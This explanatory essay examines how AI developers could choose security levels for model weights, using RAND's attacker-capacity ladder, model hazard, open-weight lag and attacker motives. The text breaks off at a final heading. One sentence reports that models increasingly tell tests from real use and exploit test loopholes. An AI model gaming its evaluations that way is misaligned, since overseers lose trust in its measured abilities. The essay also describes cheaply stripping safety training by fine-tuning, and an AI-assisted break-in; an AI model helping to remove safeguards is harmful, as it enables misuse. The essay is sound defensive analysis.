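# Setting security levels for AI model weights: the harm a stolen model could do or the attackers it attracts

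## What a security level for model weights specifies

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the computers to run them can use the model without the developer's restrictions, so developers try to protect the weights of their best models. People who work on this problem define levels of protection by the strongest attacker each level should stop, from hobbyists at the lowest to the intelligence services of the most capable states at the highest.

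No developer can give every model the highest level, because the strictest measures are expensive, they slow down the researchers who work with the model, and some take years to put in place. The two obvious criteria for choosing a model's level are the harm to the public that could follow if its weights were stolen and how much states, criminals and competitors want them. The two criteria often lead to the same level. When they don't, a developer that uses the wrong one either wastes effort or leaves a dangerous model exposed.

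### What a copy of the weights gives its holder

The standard work on the subject is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. RAND concentrates on the weights, ahead of source code or training data, because everything expensive about a model goes into producing them. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief pays none of this, and needs only the model's architecture and computing power to run it. The architecture is the structure the weights fit into, and someone who has the weights may be able to work it out from them. RAND put the price of the computing power in 2024 at less than half a cent for about 750 words of text.

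The size of the weights gives the defender one advantage. The weights of a frontier model (one that matches or beats the most capable of its time) fill terabytes, so copying them is easier to notice and block than the loss of an architectural idea, which an engineer can carry out in memory.

Developers restrict a commercial model partly through safeguards on their own servers, such as filters on requests and answers, monitoring for misuse, and the power to close an account. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without these safeguards. Developers also train the model to refuse certain requests, and this training is part of the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that a thief could remove these refusals and distribute an unrestricted version at scale.

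Removing a model's safeguards is cheap and usually done by fine-tuning, a short bout of extra training on chosen examples. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the evidence. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues did something similar with about a hundred examples, and Qi and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's refusals. An attacker doesn't strictly need the weights, since Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections through its developer's fine-tuning service for customers. But the job costs far less with the weights, and a developer can withdraw a fine-tuning service.

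Developers have tried to build models that resist hostile fine-tuning, with some success. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than a hundred experts contributed, reports that filtering harmful material out of the training data can be ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added afterwards. OpenAI also tried hostile fine-tuning on its own gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone may download, and reported that the results stayed below its thresholds for high capability. However, companies take these precautions with models they intend to release. A stolen closed model might have none of them and would, on average, be more capable. Copies also can't be recalled once they have spread.

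### RAND's ladder

RAND based its levels on a second scale, which sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. An attack's class depends on the people, time, money and prior access that go into a single operation.

| Class | People and time | Budget, up to | Starting position | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security experience, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyists |
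| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have fewer resources but real access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | A hundred people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
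| OC5 | A thousand people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

The budget grows a millionfold from the first row to the last. RAND treats the classes as cut points on a continuum, and each class can do everything the class below it can. RAND grades the operation rather than the attacker's full ability, so a capable hacker group that attacks indiscriminately, or without much interest in the target, counts as OC2 regardless of what it could do with more effort.

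The security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the attacker categories by number. An SL1 system can likely stop amateur attempts (OC1). A company gets much of the way there by using a modern cloud provider, requiring two-factor authentication and logging who opens what. An SL2 system can likely stop most opportunistic efforts by professionals (OC2). At this level, the developer keeps the weights only on servers, tracks the copies on its network and has outsiders review its defences. SL2 does not cover threats from the company's own staff, which RAND counts among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

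SL3 adds defences against staff and criminal syndicates (OC3). Fewer people have permission to use the weights, and even they can reach them only through software that makes copying hard. SL4 should likely stop most standard operations by the leading state agencies (OC4). At this level RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose machines at the critical points, so special hardware limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. For a file of several terabytes, a low enough limit makes theft over the network very slow. At SL5 the weights are kept on a completely isolated network, except when in production use, and nobody gets physical access without supervision. RAND also calls for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

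RAND defines SL5 less confidently than the four lower levels. An SL5 system is one that could "plausibly" be claimed to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5), where the lower definitions use "likely". In 2024 RAND also judged SL5 to be out of reach, and thought that achieving it would probably require help from the national security community. RAND's later study, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, concludes, however, that highly secure centres for running models could be built today with proven technology if users accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Such a centre might suit a defence ministry, but it would be very different from a commercial service that the public can reach over the internet at any hour.

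These levels rest on expert judgement, which RAND gathered from 32 interviews and a set of workshops. RAND listed 38 ways an attacker might get at the weights, had experts score how feasible each one was for each class of operation, and generally assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers could manage the attack. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A claim that a company has reached SL2 is therefore more informative than a claim that it has reached SL4.

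The feasibility scores behind the levels concern one operation at a time, and RAND warns that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For example, if a system stops 95% of operations of some class (an invented figure), attackers have a 5% chance of success with one attempt, 40% with ten and 92% with fifty. Real attempts are not independent, since they meet the same defences and attackers learn, but more attempts still raise the chance of theft. Two models with the same security level can therefore have very different chances of being stolen if many attackers want one and hardly any want the other.

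The levels also depend in a second way on how much attackers want the weights. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most. The same agency may therefore count as OC4 or OC5, depending on how much it wants the weights. The definitions do not depend in this way on the harm a stolen model could do.

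### Defining a level and assigning one

If a developer wants to keep model weights from a given class of attacker, a security level specifies what that will take. It doesn't specify which weights need that protection, just as a fire door's sixty-minute rating indicates how long the door should hold but not which rooms need one. RAND writes that the security levels do not in themselves imply what security outcomes are required, and serve only to relate the measures a company takes to the results it can expect.

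The RAND report's remarks on scope come closest to a rule for assigning levels. RAND leaves out models whose weights nobody deems "critical to secure", and it gives a risk to public safety from the model's capabilities as one reason, among others, to deem them critical. Elsewhere it mentions the long-standing commercial motive of protecting intellectual property, and national security, which it treats as a newer concern. It also expects that developers may one day choose security measures according to each model's assessed risk. This suggests basing levels on harm, but RAND does not develop the idea, and it notes that assessing large-scale risk from models was a young field. The only models it firmly excludes are open-weight ones, because guarding one copy achieves nothing when anyone may download the weights.

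Two years later, RAND extended the security levels from weights to the research know-how behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls its framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive". Its conditional question leaves each organisation to specify the asset and the capability of the adversary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a company might hold its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2 if it thinks adversaries are more likely to go after the weights. They also list an insight's potential to enable harmful capabilities among the things an organisation should consider. They summarise the choice as weighing value and potential for misuse against the cost of protection, but do not say how much each should count.

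So the required security level, the level a model ought to have rather than the one it has, needs a justification from outside the scale of levels. One candidate is model hazard, the harm to the public that could follow if someone stole the weights and used or spread them. The other is attacker interest, how much a given attacker gains from having the weights and so how hard it will try to steal them. The two coincided in December 2026, when, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), US officials revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software capable of breaking certain encryption standards that protect financial systems and communications. A stolen model that could produce such software might do great harm, and almost any intelligence service would want it, so either consideration supports requiring the highest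 security level.

A trading firm might have a model that forecasts commodity prices slightly better than anyone else's. Competitors would pay well for a copy, and a disgruntled employee might sell them one. If the weights leaked, the firm would lose its advantage, but the public would suffer little harm. The model needs SL3 if the level depends on who would want to steal it, because industrial spies and disgruntled employees belong to OC3, but SL1 would be enough if the level depends on the harm a stolen copy could do.

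Each security level is defined by the attackers it is meant to stop, so an estimate of who will try to steal the weights translates directly into a level. An estimate of the harm a stolen model could do leads to a level only once it is clear whose possession of the weights would bring about that harm. Attacker interest alone, however, does not settle whether stopping a determined competitor is worth the expense, or who besides the owner has reason to care about the theft.

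### Thefts so far and the state of present defences

As of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, according to Bengio and colleagues, and no confirmed case appears to have come to light in 2026 up to early December. Some weights have leaked, however. The weights of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, appeared online in March 2023, and in January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that performed nearly as well as GPT-4. Of these, RAND counts one certain case, and perhaps a second, of a leading model leaking irretrievably. Neither leak shows much about how well a developer's defences would hold up against a determined outsider.

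Other incidents fall short of weight theft. In September 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI during security testing and reached private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). Private code is not the same as weights, but the episode shows that outsiders could get some way into the company. The same month, three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, warned about distillation, in which one company trains its model on the answers of another company's model. They attributed large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok to six China-based firms, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). RAND includes distillation in its list of attacks, but distillation produces a different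 model that imitates the first, and the original weights never leave the developer.

The absence of any confirmed theft is less reassuring than it looks at the highest security levels. State-backed intruders mostly stay hidden for years, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the great majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A theft by an amateur would probably be noticed because the weights would turn up online, but a state that wanted the weights for its own use would have every reason to keep quiet. The lack of confirmed thefts is therefore fair evidence that frontier weights have not spread widely through theft, but weak evidence that no state has stolen them.

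Estimates of present security are rough, and most are second-hand. In a May 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force that wants to make SL5 available to American developers, gave a personal estimate that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. A few advanced ones might be starting on SL4, and some were much lower (Thiergart 2025, *Security*).

The latest estimate comes from a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026, which placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The report relied on two people familiar with the matter, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the security of both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic conceded in a risk report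 of August 2026, as Mehta notes, that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. Since SL3 is meant to cover insiders, that admission is consistent with Rosen's assessment. These accounts give no clear sign of improvement since May 2025, when, by Thiergart's guess, most frontier developers were already moving to SL3. The comparison is loose, since her guess is an impression of a whole industry and the later accounts concern two companies.

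Bengio and colleagues found that some developers commit to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment on security. They expect a coordinated effort could bring some improvements fairly quickly, but that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would likely take years. A developer that waits until a model is finished to decide that it needs SL4 will probably have the model well before the protection. Developers therefore have to set the required level by forecasting what the model will be able to do or who will want it.

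## Model hazard: the harm stolen weights could do

Model hazard is the public harm that could follow if a model's weights were stolen. Estimating it starts with forecasting what the model will be able to do. It doesn't include the likelihood of theft, which depends on the attackers and the defences, so two models can be equally hazardous even if thieves want only one of them. It also excludes the developer's losses and any harm that customers do through the developer's servers, where filters and account bans still work.

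A stolen model's hazard depends on what the model can do with its safeguards removed, who could use it that way, how severe and reversible the harm would be, and what defences society has.

### What goes into an estimate

The harm a stolen model could do depends on its abilities without refusals, since a thief can remove those cheaply. Some models barely refuse anyway. When the safety non-profit SaferAI gave offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

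An ability makes a model more hazardous only if the lack of that ability was keeping people from doing harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous abilities, concentrates on biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. It puts nuclear weapons in a secondary category for further study and notes that anyone trying to build one would still face physical barriers, such as the need for fissile material.

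The number of people who could misuse the model matters as much as what it can do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing potential misusers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model that helps novices make a known pathogen greatly increases the number of people who could cause harm, while one that helps only experts design a new pathogen increases the harm a few people could do. OpenAI has separate thresholds for these two capabilities.

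Running costs are unlikely to stop many people from using a stolen model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, at advertised prices, one long attempt cost roughly $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese models. Neither model got through the whole network, and a thief would also have to find machines large enough to run the stolen weights.

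OpenAI's severity threshold is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Nobody can undo the theft of weights, but some of the harms that follow are easier to repair than others. A company can repair its software and restore its files after an attack, but deaths in an epidemic can't be reversed.

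The harm a stolen model could do depends partly on society's defences. The same model would be less hazardous, for example, if software updates reached users faster. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes its security fixes before users receive them. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, showed that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could work backwards from the published fixes to the flaws and build an attack for about $1,000 of computing. The attack let them read files on the computer of anyone who opened a web page containing it. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that finding the flaw is only one step towards doing harm, because an attacker would still have to plant the page where victims would visit it.

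Even with hindsight, people disagree about how these parts combine. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected defenders. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be a disaster if the model reached criminals. Lambert argued that autumn that a leak would have sped up existing risks but not created new kinds of risk, because GLM-5.3 had comparable abilities and little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed within weeks. At the end of October Lambert still largely held his view but was "nervous about it".

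Lambert's comparison leaves out the head start defenders had before GLM-5.3 was released. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that defenders with access to Mythos Preview had by then found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has an interest in that account, but the head start was real. GLM-5.3 therefore met better defenses than a Mythos leak in April would have, so the mild consequences of its release understate the hazard Mythos posed in April.

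### The case for setting the level by hazard

The argument for basing the required security level on hazard has three premises. First, a requirement meant to protect the public should depend on the harm a stolen model could do to the public. Second, developers can test for dangerous abilities before release, while attackers keep their intentions mostly secret. Third, strong security is expensive, so developers should reserve it for the models that warrant it. If these premises are right, a developer should test each model for dangerous abilities and use the results to set the model's security level.

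It is hard to dispute that public security requirements should depend on harm to the public. A developer has its own reasons to protect valuable weights, so a regulator has little to add if nobody else would suffer from their theft. This supports exempting harmless models from public requirements, but it doesn't show that two equally hazardous models need the same security level. The public's expected loss depends on how likely a model is to be stolen as well as on the harm that would follow.

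What counts as harm is also debatable. OpenAI leaves persuasion out of its framework because the risk does not fit its definition of severe harm. Bengio and colleagues observe that company frameworks generally give less attention to unlawful surveillance and to intimate images made without consent. A hazard rating based on these policies could be low even for a model that would do a lot of damage in these ways.

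The premise about testing is harder to defend. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In the same month Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest public model, might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. It added that ruling out the next threshold might soon be difficult or impossible. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed.

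A thief also has advantages over the tester, because the thief can fine-tune the weights on new data, connect the model to better tools, and keep trying as techniques improve. The same stolen weights can therefore become more dangerous in the years after the developer's last test. For this reason, OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Tests can also come too late. A test shortly before release is early enough to inform the release decision, but a thief can steal the weights as soon as they exist. By the time a test shows that the model needed SL4, the model may have spent months at SL2.

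Developers have partial answers to these problems. OpenAI tests versions of its models that rarely refuse, using the best tools available, to approximate what a determined misuser could get out of them. If it plans to release a model's weights, it also fine-tunes the model for the test. A thief would also have the weights, so it makes sense to include fine-tuning when testing a closed model that might be stolen.

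Developers can compensate for late test results by acting before a model reaches the dangerous level. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds for its early-warning tests so that a model triggers a response while it is still some way below that level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored the policies of twelve companies, argues for safety margins because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly. In 2025 several developers applied heightened safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold.

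These replies work, but they change what the hazard rating means. If no test can clear a frontier model, and uncertainty is a reason to rate it higher, then every frontier model gets the high level. The rating then shows little more than that the model is new and strong. A margin also has to be measured from a defined limit, and Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies' policies below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept.

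An outside body with access to a model can repeat a hazard test and publish the result, whereas few outsiders can check a claim about what a foreign intelligence service plans to steal. This gives regulators a good reason to prefer rules based on hazard, though it has no bearing on whether hazard matters most.

Reserving SL4 for the most hazardous models would save money, but so would any other sensible way of sorting models, such as reserving it for the ones spies most want. The saving may also be smaller than it looks, because much of the expense of a high level goes into buildings, hardware and staff that can serve several models. Once a developer has a secure facility, the main drawback of adding another model is probably the inconvenience to the people who work with that model.

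The largest gap in the case for setting security levels by hazard is that a developer can't tell from a hazard estimate which attackers to expect. If a model could help novices make a known pathogen, the dangerous users are people who could not break into an AI company themselves. They would get the weights only after a more capable thief sold them or put them online, so the developer has to keep out thieves who may have no interest in pathogens. If the model is useful only to a state weapons programme, the thief and the user are probably the same, and the required level is SL4 or SL5. To set a level from a hazard estimate, a developer also needs to work out how the weights would reach the people who could do harm with them.

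### Marginal hazard and the open-weight lag

Some of the harm that stolen weights could do might happen even without the theft. Marginal hazard is the expected harm with the theft minus the expected harm without it. If anyone can download a model that does the same things equally well, stealing a closed one adds little expected harm.

The idea of marginal risk comes from the debate over releasing weights. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration counted a risk of open weights as marginal only if it went beyond the risks from closed models, weights already released, and non-AI technology such as search engines. The marginal risk of a stolen model is what it would let a misuser do beyond what they could already do with public weights, other technology, and the developer's own service if they can get past its filters.

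How long a model keeps its marginal hazard depends largely on how soon open-weight models catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a composite index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

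The research group Epoch AI makes similar comparisons on its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's separate index of hacking ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) matched one open-weight model with earlier closed ones in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The lags given below for that model follow from the models' release dates.

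| Estimate | Ability compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General, GLM-5.2 only | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 only | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 only | 6 to 7 months |

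Together, Raschka's and Barry's figures suggest that open-weight models lag further in hacking than in general ability, but CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2. The measured lag also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are private. Developers may be tuning their models to the public questions, which would make the longer figure more accurate. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and its figure has since shrunk.

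The evidence for biology is thinner. Zhang notes that when OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, so it hardly lagged there. A developer therefore has to work out marginal hazard separately for each dangerous ability rather than rely on an overall score.

The lag gives a rough estimate of how much sooner a thief gets an ability by stealing the weights than by waiting for an open-weight model. Suppose a developer finishes a model *a* months before release, an open-weight model matches it *L* months after release, and a thief takes the weights when they are *t* months old. The theft then brings the ability forward by *a* + *L* − *t* months. If the developer finishes two months before release (an invented figure) and the lag is six months, a theft in the first month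 brings the ability forward by at least seven months, and a theft in the seventh month by at most two. Raschka cautions that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make *a* larger.

Those months matter more for some harms than for others. Criminals could use a stolen hacking model straight away against unpatched software. A weapons project that takes three years would gain a few months' start at most if open-weight models soon caught up. If the thief publishes the weights, everybody gets the model's abilities early. A thief who keeps them secret limits the harm to one user but gives defenders no warning.

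Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, draws a bleaker conclusion from the same trend. On his reading, the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies no longer think such hacking ability can be limited to benign users, so organisations must prepare. That is good advice to organisations but a weak argument against protecting weights, because a theft would take away some of the time defenders have to prepare. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, and the vulnerabilities defenders found with Mythos Preview show that they can use it.

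Marginal hazard can also fall because defences improve. But the decline is not guaranteed. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview had made. By late September Fasano and colleagues were describing GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model that had done so, but the next jump may take longer to match, or open-weight developers may withhold the model that matches it. Even when an open-weight model catches up, not everyone can run it immediately. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year, so the delay can be longer for people without access to large machines.

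Because of this lag, a developer can move a model to a lower security level as it ages. But a stronger model will have replaced it by then, so the developer still has to keep the higher level ready for whichever of its models is currently ahead of the open-weight ones. Measures that take years to build have to be started before the model that needs them exists, because its marginal hazard lasts only a few months.

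### When the marginal argument fails

A rival's closed model becomes available to a thief only if the rival's protection fails, so a company should not count it as available when estimating the marginal hazard of its own model being stolen. Suppose that four companies hold closed models with the same dangerous ability, and that no open-weight model has it. Each company could reason that a thief it turned away would rob one of the others, so its own security makes little difference. If all four relax their security for this reason, the thief will succeed somewhere and the full harm will follow, even though every company had put the marginal hazard near zero. Weights that anyone can already download do count as available, because no amount of security will bring them back.

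Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could lead companies to weaken their standards collectively. NTIA favoured marginal analysis, but also said that it isn't wise to distribute an unsafe system just because equally unsafe ones exist. OpenAI's policy allows it to relax its safeguards after a rival's unsafe release, but only under conditions meant to prevent a race to the bottom.

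Marginal comparisons can also mislead when a developer makes them one model at a time. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial increase overall. If each new model raised the possible harm by 10% over the last, no single step would look alarming, but ten steps would multiply the harm by about 2.6. One remedy is a fixed baseline. OpenAI, for instance, compares a model with the tools available in 2021 to judge whether it gives novices real help with biological weapons.

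A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because over time it will flag more and more models that add nothing to what anyone can download. It is the right comparison for deciding whether an ability is dangerous at all. To decide how much danger a particular theft would add, the developer should compare the model with the weights that are public at the time, and with rivals' closed models only to the extent that somebody is likely to steal them.

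## Attacker interest: who would want the weights and why

The likelihood that a model's weights will be stolen depends partly on who wants them. Attacker interest is what a given attacker would gain from the weights, and it is separate from attacker capacity, which is the skill, money and access the attacker could use to steal them. A start-up may badly want a competitor's model but employ nobody who could break in, while an intelligence agency that could break in may have no use for the model.

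Interest in stealing a model's weights depends on both the attacker and the model. A trading firm's competitors would want its price forecaster but a foreign army wouldn't, so no single figure can express how attractive the model is. Interest also depends on the alternatives to theft. An attacker that can rent nearly the same model for a few dollars gains little from stealing it, however good the model is.

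Roughly, an attacker gains from trying to steal the weights if *p*(*V* − *S*) > *C* + *R*, where *V* is the value of the weights to the attacker, *S* is the value of its best substitute minus what that substitute costs, *p* is the chance that the operation succeeds, *C* is the cost of the operation, and *R* is the expected loss from getting caught. The attacker's interest is *V* − *S*, while its capacity raises *p* and lowers *C*. RAND notes that states build their hacking tools once and use them many times, so one more operation costs them far less than developing the tools did. A state may therefore attack a target of only moderate interest that a criminal group would leave alone.

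### How interest selects the operation

RAND's five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) grade operations rather than actors, so they reflect an attacker's interest as well as its capacity. A top state can run a hundred or more OC4 operations and a handful of OC5 operations each year, and these have to cover every target it cares about, including foreign ministries, arms makers and telephone networks. An AI developer will probably face an OC4 operation only if an agency ranks the developer's weights among its top few hundred targets, and an OC5 operation only if they are near the top of the list.

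Weaker attackers are limited by capacity, since a hobbyist can't run an OC4 operation however much they want the weights. The class to expect from any attacker is the highest one that it can run and that the weights are worth to it. Money can expand what an attacker can do, because a company that can't break in itself may be able to hire a criminal group or bribe an employee.

RAND's feasibility scores also apply only to attackers who already want the weights. The experts had to consider whether an attacker would be willing to carry out an attack, given its costs and risks, if stealing the weights required it. The scores therefore don't measure how many attackers want a given model's weights.

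### Criminals

Most criminals want money, and the obvious way to make it from a stolen model is to sell access. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty blog post, Banerjee argues that this would rarely be profitable, because even a state such as Russia lacks the chips and scale to undercut OpenAI's prices. The exception would be an unreleased model that was better than anything else on the market at its price. Even then, Banerjee expects the developer would release its best model and win the customers back, unless bureaucracy slowed it down.

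The argument holds for ordinary customers but is less clear for those whom developers turn away, since a fraudster might pay extra for a model without filters or account bans. But these customers can already download open-weight models that refuse almost nothing, such as GLM-5.2. A thief could charge them only for whatever the stolen model did better, and only until open-weight models caught up. Selling access also exposes the thief to detection. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a model to react to a secret phrase and then try the phrase on any suspicious service. So selling access looks like a poor reason to steal weights, even with customers who don't care where the model came from.

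A thief who sells the weights doesn't need computers to run the model, but does need a rich buyer. Banerjee guesses that another state might pay more than $100 million, but then doubts it because open-weight models are only months behind. The likely buyers are states racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities), and most of these states have their own spies, who could try to steal the weights instead.

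Still, even a much lower price could tempt a criminal group. RAND assumes a budget of up to $1 million for an OC3 operation. Leaving aside the risk of arrest, an operation that spent the full amount would need a 1% chance of success to break even if the weights sold for $100 million, and a 10% chance if they sold for $10 million. An OC4 operation that spent its full $10 million budget would need a 10% chance at the $100 million price, while a $1 billion OC5 operation would lose money at either price even if it succeeded. Resale could therefore attract attackers that only SL3 or SL4 would stop, if they could find a buyer, though nobody has publicly documented such a sale.

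A thief who has no buyer and no computers to run the model can still extort the developer by threatening to publish the weights unless it pays. A developer with more to lose might pay more. The developer has less reason to pay because it can't check whether the thief has deleted every copy, but companies sometimes pay over stolen customer records despite the same problem.

Criminals also have easier ways to make money from AI than stealing weights. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told the US Congress that fairly unsophisticated criminals were already making and selling AI-generated ransomware. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic. He expects automation to make thinly defended targets, such as those in healthcare and local government, worth attacking. A group that can make money from these targets has less reason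 to spend months trying to break into an AI company.

An activist who believes that AI should be free to everyone might steal the weights to publish them rather than to make money. Publishing them requires neither hardware to run the model nor customers to pay for it. Banerjee thinks it very unlikely that such activists could break into a leading developer, but an employee with the same convictions might already have access.

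### Rival companies

A rival developer wants to match a competitor's model without paying for the research and training behind it. Stolen weights would give it the same performance at once, but it could hardly sell the stolen model, because the original developer might recognise it and sue. The rival would have to keep the weights for internal use, such as generating training data for its own models, and any employee who knew about them could reveal the theft.

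An established AI company may prefer to steal research methods rather than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen weights are useful immediately, whereas stolen methods help a thief build successive generations of models, provided it has the computing power, data and engineers. A large rival has all of these. The weights reveal a model's architecture but, in Banerjee's view, little else about how the developer made it. The exception is a model trained on the developer's internal documents, because a thief could ask the model about them. Banerjee adds that an attacker who stole the weights would probably have taken many of the methods too.

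Distillation, training a model on another model's answers, is cheaper than either kind of theft. The rival collects the answers through user accounts, without breaking in, and ends up with a model it can sell under its own name. The imitation is imperfect, however, and the method works only on models the rival can query.

### States

Paid access to a model serves many of a state's purposes. Meserole told Congress that hackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents in their operations, from scouting a network to taking data out of it. But the developer can see what its customers do with the model. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had disrupted a suspected Russia-linked espionage campaign, one of several misuses of Claude over the previous eight months, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

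If a state stole the weights and ran the model on its own machines, nobody could close its account or learn from its requests which networks it planned to attack. An intelligence service might value that privacy more than a modest improvement in the model. Open-weight models offer the same privacy, so a closed model is worth stealing mainly while it can do something that open-weight models can't.

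Breaking encryption would be one such ability. Faisal reports that the NSA says adversaries already collect encrypted data to read once they can. A state with a large archive of such data would very highly value a model that could find weaknesses in the encryption. Once a developer has found a weakness, though, the state needs only the write-up, which is far smaller than the weights and easier to steal. The weights would be worth more for discoveries that nobody has made yet.

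Banerjee sees decent value in stealing models that developers use internally but haven't released, if the models speed up AI research. Suppose such a model made a company's research five times as fast, and nothing as good was available for download. A state that had fallen behind couldn't rent or distil the model, but it could steal it to speed up its own research. It would still need researchers, and enough computers both to run many copies of the model and to carry out experiments, so only a few countries could gain much. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model that doesn't speed up research may be worth less to a thief.

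States also have reasons to be patient. Exposure would damage a state's diplomatic relations, which is why Banerjee thinks states are unlikely to publish stolen weights. A discovered theft would also lead developers to tighten their security, so an attacker might get only one chance, although Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if it got many. A state that expected only one chance would have good reason to save it for a sufficiently valuable model. If so, a year without an attempt is weak evidence that the state lacks interest.

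### What attackers have gone after so far

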